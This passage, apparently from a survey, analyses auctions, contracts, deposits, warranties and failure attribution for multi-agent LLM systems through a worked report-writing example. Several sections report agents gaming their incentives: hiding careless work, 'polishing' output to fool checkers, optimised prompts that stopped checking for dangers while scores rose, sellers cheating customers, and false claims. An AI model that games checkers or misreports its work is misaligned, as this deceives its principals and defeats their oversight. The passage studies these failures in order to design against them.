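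A second-price auction can also settle on the wrong winner. For example, suppose one agent values winning at 1 and bids 100, while another values it at 2 and bids 0. The first agent wins and pays nothing. Neither can gain by changing its bid, because the second agent would have to pay 100 to win.

Their remedy is to give every agent a clone with the same abilities. If a writer and its clone both bid $0.80, the highest and second-highest bids are equal, so the buyer pays what the seller receives. The clone also makes extreme bids risky, because a writer that bids too low loses to its clone, and one that bids too high can no longer count on paying a low second bid.

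Chang and colleagues tested this on a simple chain, in which agents had to move right to reach a reward of 0.8. Without clones, no payment rule led to the best route. Bids fell almost to zero when winners paid their own bids, as in the bucket brigade, because a lone agent had no reason to pay more. They also fell almost to zero when buyers paid sellers the second-highest bid. When sellers received the highest bid but buyers paid the second-highest, bids stayed close to the correct values, but the agent that moved left outbid the one that moved right. Adding clones stopped bids from collapsing under the first two rules, which conserved money, and agents learned faster under the second-price version. Clones didn't remove the bubbles under the third rule, which created money, because learned bids vary at random and two clones rarely bid exactly the same amount.

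If clones compete away every difference between the bids, the winner pays exactly what the state is worth and makes no profit. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) objects that no independent agent would take on risk for zero expected return, or clone itself and compete away its own profit. The objection is weaker in an internal market, where one owner decides which agents take part. A losing clone also adds little work, since it bids but doesn't do the job. But if balances stay near zero, the owner can learn little from them about which agents to keep.

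### A lone buyer can bankrupt the chain

Gemp and colleagues look at what happens between perfect competition and none. In their system, as in the bucket brigade, each agent buys the current state, works on it and resells it. Its profit is

profit = price received − price paid − cost of the work,

with the final reward taking the place of the price received for the last agent. An analyst that buys the retrieved state for $0.55, spends $0.20 and sells the result for $0.78 makes $0.03.

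They compare three payment rules. The table applies them to the analysed state in the report example, first with two writers who value it at $0.80 and $0.70, and then with the stronger writer alone. It assumes that the weaker writer bids its full value and, in the first-price auction, the stronger writer has learned to bid just above that amount.

| Payment rule | Two writers: buyer pays | Two writers: seller receives | One writer: buyer pays | One writer: seller receives |
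|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | about $0.71 | about $0.71 | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| Second-price | $0.70 | $0.80 | $0 | $0.80 |
| Credit-conserving second-price | $0.70 | $0.70 | $0 | $0 |

Under the ordinary second-price rule, whoever runs the market has to make up the difference, which is $0.10 with two writers and $0.80 with one.

The right-hand side of the table shows a monopsony, a market with only one buyer, who can therefore push the price down. If the only writer pays $0.01 for an analysis that cost the analyst $0.20, the analyst goes bankrupt. The retriever then has nobody to sell to and fails as well. Production stops, and the surplus of $0.50 per report that the chain would have created is lost.

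Gemp and colleagues produced this collapse in a simulated translation market. Each agent could translate between two languages at a given cost, and the market had to find a cheap route from a source language to a target language for a reward of $1.00. Translating directly from French to English cost $0.50, while going through Spanish cost $0.02. With one agent for each pair of languages, buyers often had no competition, because some languages had only one onward route and others had several, of which only one led to the target. Under the first-price and credit-conserving rules, these buyers paid almost nothing, and the agents before them could not cover their costs. As those agents went bankrupt, earlier steps lost buyers and new monopsonies formed there, until the whole market failed. Under the ordinary second-price rule, the market kept working only with large subsidies, such as $0.88 for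 a single sale of the Spanish text.

Adding competitors restored the chain, but how many it needed depended on how the agents set their bids. Since language models are poor judges of their own chances and costs, Gemp and colleagues did not ask them for prices. They gave each agent a small neural network that learns from past payments what a state is worth, and in first-price auctions also learns what fraction of that value to bid. They tried four ways of learning this fraction:

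- Mirror descent lowers the fraction after each win and raises it after each loss.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, tries different fractions and favours those that earn more than the recent average.
- Thompson sampling keeps a range of estimates of the lowest bid that would win, and picks one at random.
- The Bayes-optimal method uses the same kind of estimates but picks the bid with the highest expected profit.

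Only mirror descent and PPO kept the chain going when each step had two competitors, whose costs could differ from the base cost by up to 50%. Thompson sampling bids too low about half the time even when its central estimate is right, and in a thin market the resulting losses often break the chain. The Bayes-optimal method tends to bid low and lose, and each loss reinforces its existing estimate, so it stops learning too early. All four methods worked when each step had four competitors.

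The collapse also depends on the agents being short-sighted. Each one maximises its profit on the current sale and ignores that it will need a supplier tomorrow. A writer that planned ahead would pay at least $0.30 for the analysed state, enough to cover the analyst's and retriever's costs. Gemp and colleagues list short-sighted bidding among the limitations of their framework. An owner could also set a minimum price, but would have to know the costs.

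In tests with real language models, the choice of bidding method again made a large difference. One test simulated a research market in which agents with access to different document collections competed to add evidence, and another kind of agent wrote the final answer. The market answered 73.4% of questions correctly with mirror descent and 40.0% with PPO. Gemp and colleagues explain that PPO compares each profit with its recent average. As competition grows and margins shrink, even a profitable win can fall below that average, so the agent learns to bid too little.

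The auction can also determine how long the chain should be. In a mathematics test, some agents bid to check or improve a solution, while another bid to submit it unchanged. Work continued only while some agent valued another step more than the submitter valued handing in the answer.

These tests were still partly centralised. In the research market, a central language model first rated how useful each agent would be at the current step, from 0 to 10, and the bidding networks relied on those ratings. The agents learned what a given rating was worth, but the central model supplied most of the judgement about which agent should act.

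### Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) combines the bucket brigade with selection by wealth. Its agents all run on the same language model and differ only in their prompts. Each agent has a fixed bid, a balance and two prompts, one for deciding whether to act in the current situation and one for carrying out the action. Of the agents that want to act, the highest bidder wins and pays its bid to the previous winner. The first winner pays the system, and the last one collects the reward for the task.

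Between tasks, the system changes the population of agents. Agents pay rent periodically, and those with negative balances drop out. Wealthy agents produce mutated versions of themselves, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation. The system also rewrites the prompts of failed agents to correct their mistakes, which Qi and colleagues call exploration. Agents can therefore drop out because they pay too much for the states they buy or because they rarely win work.

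A new agent receives a bid slightly above the highest competing bid at the first step where it tries to act. This guarantees that it wins once, so its performance can be measured. The bid then never changes. Qi and colleagues also tried bids written by the language model, equal bids for everyone and bids proportional to wealth, but fixed bids worked best. Giving newcomers priority may slow progress, though. When Kwee and colleagues let their five successful agents have children, progress slowed sharply even without mutation, probably because the children always won on entry.

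Although each agent's bid is fixed, selection can still move prices towards the right values. Suppose the retrieved state is worth $0.60 and the current analyst bids $0.50. It earns $0.10 on each job and eventually has enough money to be copied. A copy that bids $0.51 takes over the work, followed by one that bids $0.52, and bids continue to rise. Copies that bid more than $0.60 lose money and disappear. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up just below the value that the best available agent can obtain. The proof assumes that the same situation keeps recurring with the same pay-offs, and that the system has some chance of creating a nearly optimal agent whenever bids are too low.

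The agents therefore have prices attached to them but never choose a price to increase their profit, which is why Gemp and colleagues argue that the agents "are not economic actors". The payments stop when training ends, and the bids then only rank the agents competing to act. Agents can't shade their bids or claim more confidence than they have, which avoids some of the gaming described earlier. But because the agents don't set prices strategically, the experiments provide little evidence about how they would behave if they could.

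Qi and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked one of its parts, using questions about company filings:

| Version | Mean accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Replacing and copying agents mattered much more than the auction. The test set had only 20 questions, so the 4.5-point difference between the full system and the version without an auction amounts to less than one question. None of these versions removed only the payments between agents, so the results don't show how much the bucket brigade contributed.

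A second comparison, on a set of mathematics problems, changed the size of the payments. Mean accuracy was 43.9% with the original settings, 41.8% with ten times the rent, 39.0% with a fifth of the reward and 40.9% with four times the reward. The mean was not very sensitive to these settings, but the best run's accuracy fell from 57% to between 44% and 47%.

Selection changed how the agents worked. In a test on scientific research questions, descendants of one agent that carried out derivations were responsible for nine of the eleven successful attempts. Its prompt grew from four general instructions to eight, which included checking that there were enough equations for the unknowns and substituting the answer back into the original equations. Qi and colleagues don't claim that any particular instruction caused a particular success, but the example suggests that selection can favour careful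 work when carelessness reduces an agent's earnings.

### Selling hidden defects to the next agent

Carelessness reduces an analyst's earnings only if it lowers the price the writer pays. The systems described so far mostly rely on buyers that can judge what they are buying. Bidders in Blocks World can inspect every block, and in the proof by Chang and colleagues, each agent can base its bid on the complete state. A writer often can't judge the analysis it buys, because two analyses may look equally thorough even though one analyst checked its quotations and the other made them up.

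Suppose writers initially expect careful work and pay nearly $0.80 for it. A careless analyst receives the same price as a careful one but spends $0.15 less on the work, so it can bid up to $0.75 for the retrieved state, while a careful analyst can bid only up to $0.60. The auction therefore gives the work to the careless analyst.

The writer bears the first losses. If it pays $0.80 for a careless analysis, it spends another $0.10 and collects $1.00 only half the time, so it loses $0.40 per report on average. Writers that keep paying this price go bankrupt, though they may have done nothing wrong. The survivors learn to pay at most 0.5 × $1.00 − $0.10 = $0.40. The table shows how this lower price changes values along the chain, and what the principal receives if competition leaves each agent with a profit of $0.02.

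| | Careful analysis | Hidden careless analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the analysed state to the writer | $0.80 | $0.40 |
| Value of the retrieved state to the analyst | $0.60 | $0.35 |
| Value of the task to the retriever | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| Total profit of the three agents | $0.06 | $0.06 |
| Principal's share | $0.44 | $0.19 |

The total surplus has halved, but every agent still makes a profit, so none go bankrupt. Prices correctly reflect the average quality of the work. A careful analyst can't re-enter the market, because it too would receive only $0.40 for its analysis. After spending $0.20, it could offer the retriever at most $0.20 for a state that the careless analyst values at $0.35.

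When agents pay for their own computing, selection by wealth makes this worse, as it does with the flat fee, because careless analysts get richer while the high price lasts and may soon be the only ones left. Both the Hayek machine and the system of Gemp and colleagues charge agents for computing, which discourages waste but also rewards an agent for skipping checks that nobody can see. Economy of Minds charges rent but doesn't charge for the computing each action uses. A careless analyst there would earn the same as a careful one, so selection would neither favour nor remove carelessness.

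This outcome is consistent with Qi and colleagues' proofs. Their theorem about bids concerns the value an agent can obtain from its reward and resale price, which can differ from its value to the principal. They also prove that rewarding only the final outcome is enough if every auction selects an agent close to the best one for that outcome. This condition can fail when quality is hidden, because the winning analyst may be the one that saves the most effort. In their analysis, bankruptcy removes agents that pay more than they earn, but a group that coordinates its bids can survive as long as the group as a whole doesn't lose money.

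The final payment can still correct much of the problem. If writers recognise careless work, they will pay only $0.40 for it. A careless analyst can then offer at most $0.35 for the retrieved state, so the careful one wins with its offer of $0.60. Writers don't have to catch every case. If they pay $0.80 unless they notice a problem, a careless analyst saves $0.15 but loses $0.40 when caught. Careful work therefore pays better as long as writers notice carelessness more than 37.5% of the time, ignoring the cost of checking.

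Selection might produce writers that check analysts' work more closely before buying it. After a writer goes bankrupt, the system could rewrite its prompt so that it checks a few quotations before bidding. The new writer would avoid some bad purchases and could pay more for good ones. But if careful analysts have already disappeared, the writer will only find that all the work on offer is careless. The system would have to reintroduce careful analysts at the same time and keep them long enough for writers to notice the difference.

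The analyst could also include a note about how it did the work. Kwee and colleagues tested a simple form of communication in a maze where two positions looked identical but required opposite moves. The agents could store one bit of memory, and after about 1,000 attempts they had learned to set it before reaching the ambiguous position, so that a later agent would know which way to turn. No agent in the maze stood to gain from a misleading bit, but a careless analyst that writes "all quotations checked" saves $0.15 and receives the higher price if the writer believes the note.

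Payments along the chain also cannot correct errors in how the principal judges the finished report. If the principal accepts every report, the writer collects $1.00 whether or not the analysis was sound, so a careful analysis and a careless one are each worth $0.90 to the writer. The writer then has no reason to pay more for a careful analysis, even if it can recognise every careless one.

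## Contracts when the quality of the work is hidden

An auction lets the principal choose between a careful analyst and a careless one. But the same analyst may be able to work carefully or carelessly, and decide which only after it has the job. Economists call this moral hazard, the temptation to cut effort when the payer cannot observe it. A contract can reduce the temptation by making the analyst's pay depend on whether the principal accepts the work.

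*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives three reasons why a supervising agent cannot see what a sub-agent did. The sub-agent reads material that never enters the supervisor's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. A model's behavior is hard to predict from its internal parameters. And a sub-agent may explain a decision without giving the reasoning that produced it.

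The owner can at least see which model ran and how many tokens it used, but these measure spending rather than how carefully the agent worked. Paying per token also encourages waste, because the agent earns more by being wordy and overthinking simple problems, as Sreenivas and Larson (2026) point out in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*.

### The smallest stake that makes care pay

Suppose the principal relies on a checker, which could be a person, a test suite or another model. The checker rejects a wrong report with probability d, the detection rate, and a correct report with probability f, the false-rejection rate. (A later section covers what determines these rates.) If the report is correct with probability p, the chance that the checker accepts it is

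acceptance = p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × (1 − d) = (1 − d) + p × (d − f).

If care raises p by Δp, it raises the chance of acceptance by Δp × (d − f). Let the stake S be the difference between what the analyst gets when the checker accepts its work and what it gets when the checker rejects it. Care then earns the analyst an extra S × Δp × (d − f) on average and costs it Δc, so care pays when

S ≥ Δc / (Δp × (d − f)).

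In the report example, Δc is $0.15 and Δp is 0.4. The table shows the smallest stake for each of three checkers if the analyst gets nothing for a rejected report. The figures in the last column hold if the retriever and the writer receive only their costs, checking is free, and the principal can still use a correct report that the checker rejected.

| Checker | Smallest stake | Careful work accepted | Analyst's average pay | Left for the principal |
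|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1, f = 0 | $0.375 | 90% | $0.34 | $0.36 |
| d = 0.5, f = 0 | $0.75 | 95% | $0.71 | −$0.01 |
| d = 0.5, f = 0.2 | $1.25 | 77% | $0.96 | −$0.26 |

The last stake is more than the report is worth. Even with the second checker, the principal would lose money by paying for care. It would do better to pay a flat $0.05 for careless work and keep $0.25, although careful work creates twice the surplus. A checker that never rejects a correct report has to catch about 77% of wrong ones before the principal prefers to pay for care.

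When d equals f, no payment creates an incentive to take care. For example, if a checker rejects 20% of all reports, right or wrong, a report has the same chance of acceptance whether or not the analyst takes care. If f is greater than d, a higher stake rewards carelessness.

*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) gives a more general form of the rule. The smallest budget is the difference in cost between careful and careless work, divided by one minus the sum of two error rates, which are how often careless work passes and how often careful work fails. In the report example with a perfect checker, these rates are 50% and 10%, so the budget is $0.15 / 0.4 = $0.375, as before. For a given cost difference, the budget depends on the gap between the pass rates, not on how hard the task is. An analyst whose chances of passing were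 50% with care and 10% without would need the same $0.375 stake.

The stake can be much smaller if the principal can check how the analyst worked. If a log reliably recorded whether the analyst had compared each quotation with its source, a stake of $0.15 would be enough, because a careful analyst would no longer lose pay through bad luck.

### Deposits and bankruptcy

A deposit raises the analyst's stake without raising its pay. The analyst hands over some credits before starting work and loses them if the checker rejects the report, so its stake is the pay plus the deposit.

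With the second checker, the principal can pay $0.24 for an accepted report and require a deposit of $0.51, which together make the necessary stake of $0.75. A careful analyst then breaks even. The analyst's average cost to the principal falls from $0.71 to $0.20, so the principal keeps the whole surplus of $0.50. The penalty in the auction example worked the same way. The $0.50 penalty and the $0.28 price made a stake of $0.78, which makes care worthwhile if the principal catches at least 48% of wrong reports and never rejects a correct one.

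False rejections make deposits risky for good agents. With the third checker, the break-even contract pays $0.49 and requires a deposit of $0.76. The checker rejects 23% of a careful analyst's reports. After the cost of its work, the analyst gains $0.29 on each accepted report and loses $0.96 on each rejected one, which is more than it gains from three accepted reports.

A deposit also works only if the agent has enough credits to lose. Contract theorists often assume limited liability, meaning that the agent never has to pay the principal. Deposits relax that limit, but an agent still can't lose more credits than it has. Suppose the analyst facing the second checker has only $0.20 left. Its stake is then $0.44, which is too little to make careful work profitable, so the agents closest to bankruptcy have the weakest reason to be careful.

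The owner could refuse to hire an agent that cannot cover the deposit, but this would also exclude newcomers and good agents that have been unlucky. The owner could lend them credits, which it can create freely, but an agent that gets a new balance whenever it runs out has nothing at stake.

### Inspecting only some of the work

A larger deposit can also let the principal inspect fewer reports. Suppose a perfect inspection costs $0.20. If the principal inspects every report, a deposit of $0.375 is enough. If it inspects one in ten at random and accepts the others unread, inspection costs an average of $0.02 per report, but the detection rate falls to 10% and the required deposit rises to $3.75. Inspecting one in a hundred requires a deposit of $37.50.

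*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies principals that pay agents after inspecting their work and can't fine them. If such a principal can commit to an inspection rate, it can generally save money by inspecting less often and paying more each time. In theory, it could keep doing this forever, so there may be no best contract. The extreme contracts promise enormous payments with a tiny probability. No real principal could afford them, and an agent that disliked risk even slightly would refuse them.

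Saig and colleagues propose two ways to rule out such contracts. The first requires that inspection can only reduce an agent's pay. The second assumes that the principal can't commit to an inspection rate, because once an agent expects inspections and works carefully, there is less to find and the principal is tempted to save money by skipping them. An owner can try to commit by building the random draw for inspections into the market's code, but it can also change the code.

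A cheap signal can help a buyer decide which work to inspect. Saig and colleagues used published data on answers from three OpenAI models to calculate the best contract for a buyer that can't see which model the provider runs. The buyer could observe an answer's length for free, or pay people to compare the answer with a reference. Under the best contract, the buyer paid $0.03 for any answer longer than 250 characters, had people inspect the shorter ones, and paid $0.47 for each of those they preferred to the reference. The provider's best choice was then to use GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models, and the buyer gained 14% more than under the best contract that didn't adapt inspection to length.

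This contract relies on the tendency of GPT-4o Mini, the cheapest model, to write longer answers than GPT-4o. The provider in the calculation could choose only the model, but a real provider could also tell the cheap model to write briefly, and the contract might then stop working.

### What a fine means to a trained agent

A fine affects an agent's behaviour only if something in the system responds to the loss. When an agent is trained on its earnings, the learning algorithm responds, whether or not the agent dislikes losing credits. Once training ends, a fine no longer changes the model.

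*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) uses contracts to steer agents while they learn. At each step, the principal offers a payment for each possible outcome, and the agent chooses an action that the principal can't see. The agent first learns its best response to the current payments. The principal then decides which action it wants at each step and calculates the cheapest payments that would make the agent prefer it. They repeat this until neither has a reason to change. Ivanov and colleagues prove that this takes at most T + 1 rounds for a task with T steps, if both sides solve their problems exactly.

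Small errors in the payment can matter a great deal, because a payment just below the threshold has no effect. In the report example with a perfect checker, raising the stake from $0.37 to $0.38 changes the work from careless to careful. Ivanov and colleagues suggest adding a small extra payment as a safety margin. However, without this margin, the learned contracts still came within 1–2% of the best possible result in tests on randomly generated games.

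They also tested the method on the Coin Game, in which two agents collect coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other's colour, so selfish agents take coins that are worth more to the other agent. During training, the principal's payments raised the agents' total reward to the level that fully cooperative agents achieve. The payments amounted to just over 30% of that reward. New agents that learned from scratch under these contracts followed the principal's recommendations in 80–90% of situations. Paying agents a fixed share of the total reward, with the same budget, worked much less well. This suggests that targeted payments can be more efficient than a fixed share, but the experiment did not test hidden effort, because the principal could see every move.

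Sreenivas and Larson study an agent that secretly decides which language model to use and how many tokens to spend. The principal sees only the accuracy of the answers and gives the agent a fixed share of their value. The agent uses the cheap model if its share is below a threshold and the better one otherwise.

To test this, they measured how the accuracy of real models rises with the number of tokens, and used a simple learning algorithm to make the agent's choices. In one test on mathematics problems, the agent chose between Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The theory predicted that it would switch to the larger model when its share of the value reached 36.7%, and it learned to switch at 40.9%. According to their formulas, the best contract for the small model gives the agent about 14% of the value and yields 43% accuracy. Raising the share to 37% increases accuracy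 to 70%, which leaves the principal better off.

In another pairing, the predicted threshold was 1.33, more than the entire value of the work, and the agent always used the cheap model. The better model wasn't worth its price, so the contract had not failed. Even an agent that received the full value and paid all the costs would have chosen the cheap model, because it created more surplus. In the report example with the $1.25 stake, careful analysis is worth its cost, and only the checker's errors make it too expensive to reward. Sreenivas and Larson avoid this problem in their main model by assuming that the principal can measure quality accurately and for free.

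### Selected agents and prompted agents

If the owner instead selects agents by their balances, a fine works by getting a careless agent replaced. This helps only if the replacement works differently, because a copy with the same prompt will repeat the same mistakes.

Selection is also slow when verdicts depend partly on luck. Suppose the checker catches half of wrong reports and never rejects a correct one, and the stake is $1.00, well above the minimum of $0.75. A careful analyst earns only $0.05 more per job than a careless one. Each would have to do about 380 jobs before the careful analyst's expected lead was twice the standard deviation of the difference in their earnings. An owner that retired the lower earner after 20 jobs would often retire the careful analyst.

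If the owner neither trains nor selects its agents, a fine is only text in the prompt, so its effect depends on how the model responds to it. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o cooperated too much in standard economic games and responded little to incentives, while the reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximising its payoff.

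Some newer models respond to incentives very precisely. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) had agents choose between taking a private reward of 0.35 and running a check that would protect another agent from a hidden danger. An agent that checked paid a fee but received a share of a team reward worth 1.00. The other players followed a script, so the team succeeded exactly when the agent checked. An agent that cared only about its own payoff would check when its share was greater than 0.35 plus the fee.

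GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when checking would have lowered its payoff by 0.05, and always checked when it would have raised its payoff by 0.05. Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved almost identically. Claude Opus 4.8 also switched near the break-even point, but it checked in 46% of all cases where checking lowered its payoff. Claude Fable 5 checked in 98% of such cases. Both Claude models correctly answered every question about which choice had the higher payoff. In their explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss but gave priority to protecting the other agent.

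A principal would welcome an analyst that takes care at its own expense, but this behaviour may not carry over to a slightly different situation. When Malenfant let the models play the full game without scripted partners, Fable checked 56% of the time with no fee and 6% of the time with a fee of 0.15. The scripted experiment also gave the models the exact payoff of each choice, whereas an analyst in a market would have to guess how often the checker makes mistakes.

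For prompted agents, instructions about goals may work better than fines. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), GPT-5.1 agents sold services to customers who knew less than they did. In one-off encounters, the sellers tried to cheat whether their prompt gave them no goal or told them to pursue their own interests. Cheating almost disappeared when the prompt told them to care about fairness or everyone's total gain. An owner that writes its agents' prompts can easily add such an instruction. But if it trains or selects the agents for their earnings, it will favour those that ignore the instruction whenever cheating earns more.

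### Strong incentives for the wrong thing

Raising a stake that fails to produce careful work can make matters worse. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled workers whose jobs have several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. When the parts compete for the worker's effort, tying pay strongly to the measured parts draws effort away from the rest. The best contract may then be a fixed wage, if the worker will do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay.

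Suppose the checker catches half of wrong reports and never rejects a correct one, but the analyst can now spend $0.05 on polish, such as a confident summary and citations that nobody will follow up. The checker catches only 10% of polished wrong reports. The table shows the analyst's options when the principal pays $0.75 for an accepted report and nothing for a rejected one.

| Analyst's choice | Cost | Correct | Accepted | Analyst's profit | Total surplus |
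|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | $0.05 | 50% | 75% | $0.51 | $0.25 |
| Careful | $0.20 | 90% | 95% | $0.51 | $0.50 |
| Careless and polished | $0.10 | 50% | 95% | $0.61 | $0.20 |
| Careful and polished | $0.25 | 90% | 99% | $0.49 | $0.45 |

Polish raises the chance of acceptance as much as care does and costs a third as much. The principal sets the stake at $0.75 to encourage care, but the analyst chooses careless, polished work. This creates a surplus of $0.20, less than the $0.25 from careless work under a flat fee, because the analyst now spends money on deceiving the checker. Polish becomes worthwhile at a stake of $0.25, but care only at $3.75, because polish reduces the detection rate to 10%.

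A fixed fee is therefore better than this contract, and much better if the analyst takes care without being rewarded for it. A prompted model might do so, as Fable did with scripted partners. An agent that the owner has trained or selected for high earnings probably won't. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis of how employers should divide work into jobs suggests giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different agents, so that strong incentives for one don't reduce effort on the other. The principal could also limit the number of citations, or otherwise make polish less effective.

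Malenfant found a related effect when he automatically improved agents' prompts based on their scores in the full game. The team success rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 rose from 22% to 100%, while its rate of checking fell from 51% to 0.3%. In the training tasks, the option that looked most valuable was always the dangerous one, so the new prompts led agents to avoid it without checking. When Malenfant removed this pattern, the success rate fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, the rate fell to zero. An owner that looked only at results would not have noticed the problem until the tasks changed.

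Malenfant's remedy is to train on pairs of tasks that look alike but have different hidden dangers, and to reward checking by how much it improves the outcome. Prompts produced this way kept agents checking when the pattern changed, although smaller open-weight models often failed to use what they found. The owner must already know the hidden facts in the training tasks. For research reports, the owner would have to build a set of questions with known answers, along with sources that contain known errors.

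## Claims for defects and the division of credit in joint work

The contracts discussed so far assume that only the analyst can cut corners, but the retriever can also skip a database, and the writer can drop a caveat. If the principal can judge only the finished report, it learns that something went wrong but not which agent was responsible.

### Why sharing the output gives weak incentives

Suppose the three agents split the $1.00 equally whenever the report is correct. The analyst then receives only a third of the $0.40 that careful analysis adds, about $0.13. Careful work costs it $0.15, so it works carelessly.

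Raising the analyst's share to at least $0.375 would solve this, but it would leave less for the others. Say the retriever and the writer can each save $0.08 by cutting corners, and if either does, the chance of a correct report falls from 90% to 70%. Each of them then needs a share of at least $0.08 / 0.2 = $0.40. The three shares would add up to $1.175, but the report is worth only $1.00.

Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved a general version of this result. If team members choose their own effort and only total output is visible, no rule that always divides the whole output among them can make the efficient level of effort an equilibrium. Border (2004) explains the idea behind the proof in his lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*. A member takes the right amount of care if it loses a dollar whenever its slacking costs the team a dollar. Since nobody knows who slacked,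 every member has to lose a dollar. In a team of three, total pay would have to fall by $3 when output falls by $1, which is impossible if pay always equals output. The theorem assumes effort can vary continuously. An uneven split can still work in simpler cases, such as when only the analyst has a choice.

The solution is to let total pay differ from the value of the output. The principal could promise each agent $1.00 for a correct report, so each gains the full value of its own care. That costs $3.00 for a report worth $1.00, but the principal can recover the difference through entry fees. Careful agents would expect profits of $0.80, $0.70 and $0.80 before fees, so the principal could charge them up to $2.30 in total and keep the whole surplus of $0.50. Holmström concluded that one role of a principal is to run schemes that do not balance the budget.

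The scheme gives the principal a financial interest in a wrong report. It collects $2.30 in fees and keeps $0.30 if the report is correct, but all of it if the report is wrong. Agents in an open market would have good reason to distrust such a buyer. The problem is milder in an internal market, where the owner can create credits freely and wants a real report, though the agents still need enough credits to pay the fees.

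A lasting team may manage without an outside funder. The working paper *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (Garicano, Meirowitz and Rayo, 2017) studies teams whose members have private information about how effort turns into output. Full efficiency is possible if some members hold shares in the output and pay performance bonuses to the others in exact proportion to those shares. Such bonuses depend on the members valuing the continuing relationship, and they may value it little if the owner replaces its agents every week.

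### How a claim travels along a chain

Claims instead try to make the agent that caused a defect pay for it. In the resale chain described earlier, the writer bears all the risk of a wrong report, and a warranty moves part of that risk back to the writer's suppliers.

Suppose the analyst guarantees that its analysis contains no errors, and the writer agrees to pay $0.84 for it. The writer hands over $0.44 on delivery. The other $0.40 goes into an account that neither of them can touch for thirty days. (The price is four cents higher than the earlier $0.80 because the writer expects to get $0.40 back on one report in ten.) The retriever gives the analyst the same guarantee for its sources, and the analyst holds back $0.40 of the retriever's price. A claim might then go as follows:

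1. The principal discovers that the report presents a 2019 figure as the figure for 2021, and refuses to pay the $1.00.
2. The writer compares its text with the analysis it bought. The wrong year was already there, so it claims the $0.40.
3. The analyst compares its analysis with the sources it bought. The retriever had attached the wrong year to the dataset, so the analyst claims $0.40 in turn.
4. The retriever made the mistake itself and has nobody to claim from.

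The analyst makes the same profit as it would on a good report, and the retriever is $0.40 worse off. The writer loses $0.54, compared with $0.90 without a warranty. Each agent only compared what it received with what it delivered, so none needed to see the whole system.

If the analyst had made the error, it could not have passed the claim on. The $0.40 refund is just above the $0.375 stake needed to make care profitable, so it is large enough if every such error leads to a successful claim. The refund also leaves the writer with part of its loss, so the writer still has a reason to inspect the analysis before buying it. A refund that covered the whole loss would remove that reason.

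Holding back payment ensures the money is there when a claim arrives, but it ties up credits. An analyst that does 200 jobs in thirty days has $80 held back. It can offset this by withholding the same amount from its retrievers. The retrievers have no suppliers to withhold from, so they carry the full cost.

### Where claims break down

Some defects are discovered too late for a claim. If the principal discovers only half of wrong reports within thirty days, the smallest effective refund doubles from $0.375 to $0.75. A longer claim period catches more errors but locks up more credits. Training agents on their earnings would also favour defects that surface slowly or never, such as a missing document, over misquotations that lead to a claim within days.

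Other failures have several causes. For example, the retriever might cut off a footnote and leave the source ambiguous, the analyst might choose the wrong reading, and the writer might delete the caveat that would have warned the principal. Correcting any one of these errors would save the report. If the three agents split a $0.40 refund, the analyst pays $0.13 and carelessness is profitable again, just as it was with a one-third share of the output. Charging each agent the full $0.40 restores the incentive to be careful, but it raises $1.20. The extra $0.80 has to go to someone other than the claimant, who would otherwise profit from defects.

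A buyer can also make false claims. Suppose a writer knows that its own mistake ruined the report, but a claim against the analyst would succeed 30% of the time. The claim is worth $0.12, so the writer files it. A fee of $0.18, which the claimant gets back only if it wins, makes this claim unprofitable. But the fee also deters justified claims that are equally hard to prove. (A later section covers buyers that underpay for adequate work without any claim.)

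Finally, claims passed along the chain fail when an agent can't pay. If the claim exceeds the amount held back and the retriever has no credits left, the analyst pays for an error it didn't make. If the analyst is bankrupt, the writer can't claim from the retriever, because they have no contract, and the retriever keeps its money. An agent might even go bankrupt on purpose. If agents can fund their own copies, as in the Hayek machine, one that had sold a batch of defective work could transfer its earnings to a copy before the claims came in. The owner could prevent this by making copies inherit their parent's liabilities.

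### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Whoever settles a claim has to decide where the defect entered. Researchers call this failure attribution and have mostly tested it on Who&When, a benchmark from 2025. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes the benchmark as 184 logs of failed runs, 126 from agent teams assembled by a program and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system. Human experts agreed on the "decisive error" in each log, meaning the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

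Early results were poor. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 found the right step in 31% of the program-assembled runs and GPT-4.1 in 30%, even though both were given the correct answer to the task.

Two methods from October 2026 do better. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to recognise decisive errors from the internal activations of a language model reading the log. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) uses no training. It picks out the handoffs where one agent relied on another's work, and a model called Jev judges whether the receiving agent introduced, inherited or repaired an error. Jev then reads the whole log again with these findings and names the decisive step. The table gives the share of runs in which each method found the decisive step.

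| Method | Program-assembled teams | Hand-designed system |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% |
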